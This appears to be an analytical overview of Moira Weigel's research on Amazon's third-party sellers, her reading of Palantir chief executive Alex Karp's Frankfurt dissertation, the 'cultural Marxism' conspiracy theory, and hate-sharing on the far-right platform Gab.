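The "Wild West" began around 2010, once outside sellers could pay Amazon to store and deliver their stock through a service called Fulfillment by Amazon. People could now run a business without a warehouse, and after the 2008 financial crisis many needed the income. Most of Weigel's interviewees had no retail experience, and many had lost professional or office jobs. A popular approach was "retail arbitrage", buying goods at Target or Best Buy and reselling them for more. Amazon added a barcode scanner to its app for sellers so that they could check in shops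 what each item was selling for online. Early in the pandemic, two brothers became briefly notorious for hoarding about 17,000 bottles of hand sanitizer to sell this way. Weigel thought their behavior antisocial, but pointed out that Amazon had encouraged the same practice for years.

The "Jungle" began around 2015. Amazon had started recruiting sellers in China, and people who resold goods from Best Buy now had to compete with factories.

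Weigel treats the agreement about these dates as a finding because it suggests that Amazon's decisions abruptly change what thousands of people do for a living. The dates are better evidence than the shared slang because they match changes at Amazon that anyone can look up. Many interviewees were found through the same introductions, and consultants who advise sellers like to use jungle imagery, so the slang is weak evidence. The interviews also show how the changes at Amazon affected people's work.

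### How Amazon's power reaches the sellers

Weigel's term "trickle-down monopoly" describes a bargain in which Amazon offers small businesses a share in the growth its dominance makes possible, and in return they become very vulnerable to its decisions.

Sellers come to depend on Amazon in steps. They go there because the shoppers are there. To reach subscribers to Prime, who pay a flat fee for fast delivery, they usually have to pay for Amazon's warehousing. Sellers of an identical product share a single page and compete on price. Those with their own brands compete for a high place in the search results, which depends partly on how much they sell and how reliably the goods arrive. So they buy advertising from Amazon, cut prices and often borrow to buy more stock. One Chinese seller said that Amazon-supported training courses told merchants to expect losses for their first six months, as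 Amazon had once accepted losses to grow. By the time the business works, Amazon holds its stock and much of its cash and controls its ranking. The sellers' fees also help pay for the warehouses and advertising tools that make Amazon's store stronger.

Amazon can shape how sellers work without giving them orders. One woman Weigel interviewed bought a book in Beijing about becoming a billionaire on Amazon, then chose to sell shoe inserts more or less at random. She spent 80 percent of her time adjusting keywords, according to *How Amazon turned small businesses into "day traders"* (Matsakis, 2023). Two interviewees independently said the work was more like day trading than running a corner shop.

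When something goes wrong, the seller usually bears the loss. At the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped handling goods it considered non-essential. Sellers' rankings fell, and some defaulted on loans from Amazon because the repayments were tied to sales. Others lost more than a million dollars in revenue during a suspension while they tried to reach a person who could explain it. Rivals also bought fake reviews for a seller's product so that Amazon would suspend the seller.

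In debates about monopoly, critics often accuse Amazon of copying successful products. Weigel expected to hear a lot about this, but could recall only one interviewee who raised it unprompted. The others took copying for granted and worried more about suspensions and dishonest competitors. Open-ended interviews have an advantage here, because a questionnaire based on the public debate would have included a question about copying, and many sellers would no doubt have ticked the box even if other problems worried them more.

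Customers can also bear the loss. In Reimagining the Internet's *79 Taking Stock of the Everything Store with Moira Weigel*, she discussed a Texas case in which a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that her father had bought on Amazon in 2017. Amazon argued that it was only the platform. The seller, who had an address in China, did not answer subpoenas.

Amazon disputes much of this account. It told Vice that it announces rule changes 14 days ahead and offers an appeals process and round-the-clock support. It also told Matsakis that public information contradicted Weigel's claims, and cited its own report of two million sellers worldwide and 1.5 million American jobs. Those figures show that the marketplace is large, which Weigel doesn't deny. More recently, Amazon said that over 75,000 independent sellers passed $1 million in sales in 2025. That is roughly 4 percent of sellers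 if there are still about two million, and the $1 million is before costs.

Fees are a large part of those costs. Weigel cites estimates that Amazon took about 19 percent of an average sale in the early 2010s, 34 percent some years later and more than half by 2023. The increase overstates what sellers have lost, because some of the money pays for storage, delivery and advertising that they would otherwise buy elsewhere.

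Some sellers had built multimillion-dollar businesses and called Amazon the best opportunity available. The interviews can't show whether sellers are better off than they would have been without Amazon, which would take earnings data and a comparison with similar people who never joined. Weigel's case against Amazon doesn't depend on the answer, because she objects mainly to one company having so much power over people's livelihoods. She adds that governments support small businesses with cheap loans and tax breaks, so the public has a stake in how much of each sale Amazon keeps. She favors antitrust measures and has suggested that sellers might ally with warehouse workers, but the sellers she met mostly wanted clearer rules and someone to call.

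### China, India and the planned book

One seller in Shenzhen showed Weigel a spreadsheet of her company's products, which began with tactical boots, pistol bags and throwing axes. "This kind of thing," she wrote, "is very hot in America." In 2023 Weigel put the share of third-party sales coming directly from China at 49 percent by volume. Marketplace Pulse's *China Reaches Global Majority on Amazon* has since reported that Chinese sellers outnumber American ones. It estimates, however, that sellers in the United States still bring in about $157 billion of the $305 billion in third-party sales on Amazon.com.

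Weigel thinks governments contributed a lot to the rise of Chinese sellers on Amazon. Chinese provinces spent money to get merchants to sell abroad, and Amazon worked with regional governments to recruit and train them. She also found evidence that Amazon had advised the Chinese state on duty-free warehouses, from which goods could go straight to American customers.

In *Notes Toward a World Systems Theory of Platforms*, Weigel (2025) used quantitative and qualitative methods to compare Chinese and Indian sellers and described differences in how Amazon addresses them. The title refers to the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein's theory that capitalism is a single world system in which rich countries profit from unequal trade with poorer ones. India is a good comparison because Amazon had also tried to recruit sellers there, with much less success. In 2023 Weigel said that only about 6 percent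 of third-party sellers to American customers were outside North America and China. If the same website produces such different results in two countries, its software can't fully explain them.

Her 2026 history of sponsored entrepreneurship, written with L. D. Cameron, makes a similar comparison across time, beginning with Amway, which has sold household goods through legally independent distributors since 1959. Companies were therefore using nominally independent people to expand well before Amazon's marketplace existed or algorithms could manage them. The interviews suggest that software added speed and reach, since almost anyone with an internet connection and about $40 a month could become a seller, and Amazon could suspend thousands of accounts at once.

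*Third Party*, Weigel's book in progress, comes out of the same research. In 2023 she said her longer project also covered the "aggregators", investment firms that raised billions of dollars during the pandemic to buy up Amazon brands. These firms are a useful test of her argument in the report that sellers must behave like miniature Amazons without Amazon's capital or data, because the aggregators had plenty of capital and believed they had better data. One firm in Boston raised nearly a billion dollars and had more or less disappeared by early 2023. Online shopping had slowed by then, which may explain some of the failure, but money alone evidently didn't make a business on Amazon safe.

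## Reading the politics of the technology industry: Palantir and the online right

Weigel's best-known work on technology analyzes the doctoral dissertation of Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir. The dissertation is in German and has been available since 2002. Journalists had speculated about it for years, but according to Weigel, no journalist or scholar had analyzed it. Karp writes about Freud, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons and Theodor Adorno, so Weigel's training in German literature at Yale prepared her unusually well to read it.

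Weigel begins her July 2020 essay, "Palantir Goes to the Frankfurt School", by asking how Palantir's co-founders Karp and Peter Thiel got along despite their political differences. Thiel had supported Donald Trump in 2016 and had complained about political correctness since his student days. He is a leading figure of the tech right, the founders, investors and engineers in the technology industry who hold nationalist or anti-liberal views. Many people on the right blame Marxist intellectuals for the decline of the West, but Karp had backed Hillary Clinton and called himself a socialist and a neo-Marxist. Weigel argues that the two men had nothing to quarrel about because Karp's version of critical theory retained so little of Marx.

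The tech right looked more marginal then than it does now. Weigel pointed to Thiel, a few engineers who had fallen out with Google or Facebook, and white nationalist publishers who boasted of their readership in Silicon Valley. She acknowledged that the industry had long supported Democrats. Five years later, *All your data belongs to us* (Vincent, 2025), a New Statesman review of a biography of Karp, described the sector as aligned with Trump's Republican Party.

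### Karp's dissertation

Weigel found that the main supervisor of Karp's dissertation was Karola Brede, a social psychologist at Frankfurt's Sigmund Freud Institute. People in the tech industry often say that Karp wrote it under Jürgen Habermas, the most famous philosopher of the Frankfurt School's second generation, but the front page does not name him. The difference matters because Habermas had moved away from psychoanalysis in the 1970s, and Brede thought he underrated unconscious aggression. Karp took up that subject, and published an article with her in 1997.

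Weigel is right about who supervised Karp's finished dissertation, but accounts differ on whether Habermas supervised him earlier. According to Vincent, Habermas declined to be the second reader, while Karp maintains that Habermas was his adviser for a time. The writer John Ganz, in the newsletter Unpopular Front, also says that Habermas supervised Karp until the two apparently disagreed about something.

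Karp starts by observing that people get relief from saying plainly irrational things. A speaker who breaks a taboo in the right form can express a forbidden wish and still show that he knows the rules. In Karp's view, Parsons couldn't explain this because he saw aggression as a by-product of frustration and a breach of social norms. Karp thought the drive to destroy was as basic as the drive for pleasure. He also pointed out that in Nazi Germany aggression had itself become a norm.

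For a better explanation he turned to Adorno's *The Jargon of Authenticity*, which attacks the vocabulary of German existentialists, above all Martin Heidegger. Adorno thought that words such as "authenticity" and "encounter" sounded deep and personal but were as standardized as factory goods. His objection was political. Heidegger wrote that mortals must first learn to dwell, which treats the danger of losing one's home as part of the human condition. That danger depends on things like wages and rents, and a reader who accepts it as fate has less reason to try to change them.

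Karp found Adorno's concept of jargon too loose and dismissed it as a reservoir of "Adorno-poetry". He wanted a technical concept that sociologists could use. In his version, jargon lets people acknowledge the pressures they live under and helps them adapt by making those pressures seem eternal. It also marks who belongs to a group, so speakers can vent aggression against outsiders and feel closer to one another as they do.

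Karp tested the concept on a speech that the novelist Martin Walser gave in Frankfurt in October 1998, accepting the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade. Walser attacked the public culture of Holocaust remembrance as a "moral cudgel". The audience gave him a standing ovation, but Ignatz Bubis, the president of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, did not join in and the next day called the speech intellectual arson. Karp concentrated on Walser's pronouns. Walser first describes himself in the third person, as the one chosen for the prize, and then moves to "we Germans". He never names the intellectuals supposedly forcing guilt on everyone. This makes his listeners part of a group under attack, so hitting back feels like self-defense. Karp thought critics who asked which intellectuals Walser meant had missed the point, because the speech worked through its form.

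This is good close reading, and Brede read the speech in much the same way. But she concluded that Walser had taken the side of antisemites, since his "we Germans" left out German Jews such as Bubis. Karp, who is descended from German Jews, passed no such judgment. He ended by writing that Walser probably did not understand the meaning of the speech, and that it had convinced its audience that the taboos should never have existed.

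Weigel considers this silence important. Adorno analyzed jargon so that people could recognize the domination behind it and address the needs it exploited. Karp kept much of the analysis but dropped the aim of emancipation. He also replaced Adorno's historical explanation of jargon with one based on drives, which are supposed to be timeless. Weigel notes the irony that Adorno had criticized Heidegger for the same move. She thinks a theory of this kind can easily coexist with nationalism. It also brings Karp close to Thiel, who had studied at Stanford with the French theorist René Girard and learned from him to see violence as a founding fact of social life.

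She concedes that Karp, who was writing in a foreign language, may have ended abruptly because he was in a hurry. His dissertation has 129 pages, while the other two that Frankfurt's sociology department received that year have 314 and 267. This possibility weakens her reading more than she seems to think, because a student who had run out of time would have left out the same judgment. But haste doesn't explain why Karp replaced history with drives throughout the dissertation, so that choice is better evidence for her reading.

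### From jargon to data analytics

In his dissertation, Karp claimed that by tracing patterns of speech he could uncover hidden identities and affinities, along with the violence latent in them. In Weigel's view, this account of jargon anticipates Palantir's software, which finds connections in data and whose users include agencies looking for terrorists.

She also suggests that data analytics is a jargon in Adorno's sense, and gives the example of a mortgage. Suppose a lender trains a machine-learning system on data that include zip codes and default rates. The system learns that borrowers in one zip code have defaulted more often, but its calculation does not account for whether they lost their jobs or had worse loans to begin with. When someone from that zip code applies, the system recommends a refusal, and it may not show that the zip code was the deciding factor. The correlation looks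 self-evident, and local history is treated as a fact about the applicant. If the lender follows the recommendation, past discrimination carries over into the future. Weigel adds that people who read the data as history can see that such predictions need not come true.

This criticism of machine learning is stronger without Karp. It is limited because a lender can check whether the predictions were accurate, while nobody could check Heidegger's remarks about dwelling that way. But accurate predictions don't make it fair to refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it.

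The mortgage example fits only part of Palantir's business. Vincent describes the company's main service as connecting scattered databases so that people can search them. He paraphrases a CIA analyst who was pleased that searching for a name also found misspellings of it. This kind of software doesn't make predictions. But the literary scholar Jens Martin Gurr, in *Alex Karp, Palantir and „Dual Use“ in the Humanities* (2026), lists predictive policing among the uses of Palantir's software and quotes the company's advertising for AI-assisted identification of military targets. Weigel's worry applies to these uses, where the stakes are higher than in a loan decision.

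The weakest part of the essay is its inference from Karp's dissertation to the company. Thiel brought Karp in as chief executive in 2004, partly, according to Vincent, because Karp could sell the company's vision. The essay offers no evidence that anyone who designed the software had read the dissertation. A company set up after September 11 to help find terrorists would have looked for hidden connections under any chief executive, and plenty of data companies run by people who haven't read Adorno do the same. The dissertation is much better evidence on the narrower question of what Karp meant when he called himself a neo-Marxist, though it shows only what he thought in 2002.

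### Later readings of the essay

Michael Steinberger, whose biography of Karp appeared in 2025, called Weigel's reading "strained and implausible". Vincent replied that Steinberger had missed the point. He thinks the dissertation matters because it reveals a way of thinking that is "analytical but ahistorical", and that Weigel need not be claiming that it resembles data analytics. This position is easier to defend than Weigel's but slightly different, since she did say that the dissertation anticipates data analytics.

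Gurr thinks the essay is "simultaneously too complex and too simple". He thinks Weigel overstates the similarity between Karp's psychological patterns and Palantir's pattern-finding software, and overlooks Hegel's influence on Karp. Hegel used the German word *Aufhebung* for resolving a contradiction in a way that cancels both sides, preserves them and raises them to a higher level. Asked in 2009 how Palantir reconciled mass data with civil liberties, Karp said the Silicon Valley solution was to "remove the contradiction and move forward". At the Munich Security Conference in 2018, he used Hegel's word and said it had strongly influenced both him and Thiel. In a 2022 company video, he again described the combination of data protection and counterterrorism as Hegelian.

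Gurr's evidence is better suited to the question, because it shows Karp himself applying philosophy to the product over thirteen years. It links this habit to Frankfurt less well. Gurr finds Hegel or *Aufhebung* on seven pages of the dissertation, but the bibliography lists no work by Hegel, and "aufgehoben" is an ordinary German word. Gurr also says it hardly matters for his argument whether Karp believes any of this. His account is therefore useful for understanding how Karp reassures skeptical customers, but it doesn't explain how Karp thinks.

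The two scholars also disagree about the politics of the dissertation, which Gurr calls "distinctly leftist". They may be judging different aspects of it. Using Adorno against a speech that attacked Holocaust remembrance was a fairly left-wing choice, but the explanation Karp arrived at has little to do with Marx.

Ganz, who called the essay "penetrating", applied it to *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book by Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska about Silicon Valley's duty to defend the West. He found the book full of clichés and wondered whether Karp was deliberately using jargon to bind a national community. His answer was "maybe", and he complained that the rhetoric isn't stirring. Vincent noticed the same vocabulary, including "shared mythology" and "collective identity". But politicians have long talked like this without reading Adorno, so the style is poor evidence that Karp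 was putting his dissertation into practice.

In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X. *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the summary argues that Silicon Valley owes the United States a moral debt, that American companies must build AI weapons, and that the country should consider bringing back conscription. The British journal *The Philosopher* then invited Weigel to discuss the manifesto online with Anthony Burton, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam. The Meetup announcement includes the questions of whether Karp's Frankfurt training is reflected in the manifesto and whether the manifesto is a version of "technofascism", but not Weigel's answers. It also describes Karp's doctorate as one in philosophy, an error Weigel has corrected.

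The manifesto fits Weigel's 2020 argument that Karp's leftism would be no obstacle to nationalism. But this was easy to predict, since by January 2019 Karp was already calling Silicon Valley companies that refused to work with the American government "borderline craven", as Weigel herself reported.

### The story of "cultural Marxism"

Karp borrowed from the Frankfurt School, but far more people on the right know it as the villain of a conspiracy theory about "cultural Marxism". In this story, Marxists were disappointed that workers fought for their countries in the First World War instead of uniting against capitalism, so a group of intellectuals decided to destroy Western civilization through its culture. They fled the Nazis to the United States and took over the universities, and their followers now have influence at the highest levels of government.

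The phrase echoes Nazi propaganda about "cultural Bolshevism", and most of the supposed plotters are Jewish. Weigel traces the current version to publications of the cult-like LaRouche movement and, more importantly, to the conservative activist William S. Lind, who promoted it in the late 1990s. Lind's pamphlet included a list profiling the supposed culprits. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik copied it word for word into the manifesto he released before his 2011 attacks. Braune (2019) argued that Lind and two other proponents, Kevin MacDonald and Paul Gottfried, amplify antisemitic tropes and misrepresent the school's ideas and influence.

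In *Hating Theory* (2023), whose title she reused for her Princeton lecture, Weigel asked what had happened to this story when conservatives turned against critical race theory. Critical race theory is a body of legal scholarship, begun in the late 1970s, on how laws that look neutral can entrench racism. Weigel used Media Cloud, a database of online news, to find out when the press began covering it. Before September 2020, no more than four American stories mentioned it on any one day. There were 146 stories in January 2021 and 2,856 that June.

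Weigel then read ten books, published between 2020 and 2022, that explain critical race theory to conservatives. She chose them by sales, Amazon reviews, the authors' affiliations, and attention from other conservatives. The authors included former academics who called themselves liberals, evangelical ministers, and the Fox News hosts Pete Hegseth and Mark Levin. Before she began, she hypothesized that the books would build on the older story about cultural Marxism, cite few actual texts, and closely resemble one another, probably because they relied on a few common summaries.

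The first two held up. All ten books present critical race theory as a form or direct descendant of cultural Marxism, although their authors worry about different things, including schools, churches, corporate investment and abortion. The third was wrong, since the authors quoted so many thinkers that Weigel gave up listing them, and many of the books have hundreds of footnotes.

This led her to the idea of "hate-reading", in which people show who they are by displaying contempt for a text. These books portray "theory" as a single creature that breeds, spawns and spreads like a virus. Their authors take a scholar's admission of Marxism as proof of a plot, and the lack of one as proof that the plotters are hiding. Several call theory a religion, which suggests irrationality to liberal readers and heresy to Christian ones. Weigel thinks this vagueness is useful because it lets groups with different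 grievances hate the same thing.

The practice isn't confined to the right. Levin repeatedly called the Frankfurt School the "Franklin School" on television, and people who knew the correct name mocked him on Twitter, most of them without reading his book. Levin told his radio audience that the mockery was a pat on the back. His book had sold over a million copies by September 2021. Weigel also admits that hate-reading might describe her own method.

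She finds that the authors cite one another heavily, but this partly follows from how she picked the books. Citation by other conservatives was among her criteria, and she restored one poorly selling title because other authors in the set had cited it. Her finding about cultural Marxism is safer, since she did not select books for mentioning it. But she had no comparison group, and she grants that popular histories of ideas tend to simplify and to exaggerate the power of a few thinkers. Comparison with books on another intellectual movement would show how much of the style is peculiar to this one. The conspiracy theory also has some basis in fact. The authors like to quote a standard introduction to critical race theory that describes participants in a founding conference as "a bunch of Marxists". The theory's error is to treat scholars' influence on one another as a secret plan.

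### Measuring hostility on Gab

Books show how authors perform contempt, but not whether people gain anything by passing it on. In *Hate-sharing*, Weigel and Gitomer (2024) examined this question on Gab, a far-right social media platform, by combining ideas from literary and cultural studies with network science, which studies patterns of connection. They define hate-sharing as sharing content to disagree with it or denigrate it.

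Weigel and Gitomer found that Gab users engage with material from the other side, and that hate-sharing is common. This runs against the common theory that people become polarized because they see only opinions they already share. Hate-sharing was also associated with stronger community structure than other kinds of sharing, which roughly means that the users involved formed more distinct clusters. Users who hate-shared appeared to have substantially more influence. If this is right, showing people more of their opponents' views may give them more to be angry about.

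The finding about influence is harder to interpret because hate-sharing may win people a following, but users who already have one may also be more inclined to post hostile links. Following the same accounts over time would help show which came first. Gab is also an extreme case, and its users may reward hostility more than people on larger platforms do.

Weigel expected the ten books to cite few texts, but measurement showed that they cited dozens. The Palantir essay gave her little chance to be proved wrong in this way, because she had one dissertation by Karp and already knew what he had gone on to do. She could have compared it with the work of Brede's other students. If they also wrote about aggression without passing judgment and then became, say, therapists, Karp's restraint would tell us little about Palantir. But counting words would not have revealed the shift from "he" to "we"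 in Walser's speech or explained why it mattered, and researchers have to understand what contempt looks like before they can count it.

Weigel has repeatedly written about the Frankfurt School and its enemies. Weigel's "The Authoritarian Personality 2.0" (2022) takes its title from the 1950 study in which Adorno and three psychologists used questionnaires and interviews to look for the traits that make people receptive to fascism. "Hating Theory Today" followed in 2026, in issue 195 of the journal *October*.

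In a September 2025 lecture, Weigel discussed tech executives alongside conspiracy theorists. She treated exposés of cultural Marxism, books on critical race theory, and readings of theory by venture capitalists and chief executives as three kinds of hate-reading that differ in feeling and purpose. If the third group includes Karp, she has partly changed her mind about him. In 2020 she contrasted him with right-wing critics who project their own destructiveness onto the Frankfurt School, and described him as a student who had taken what he could use from Adorno and left the rest.
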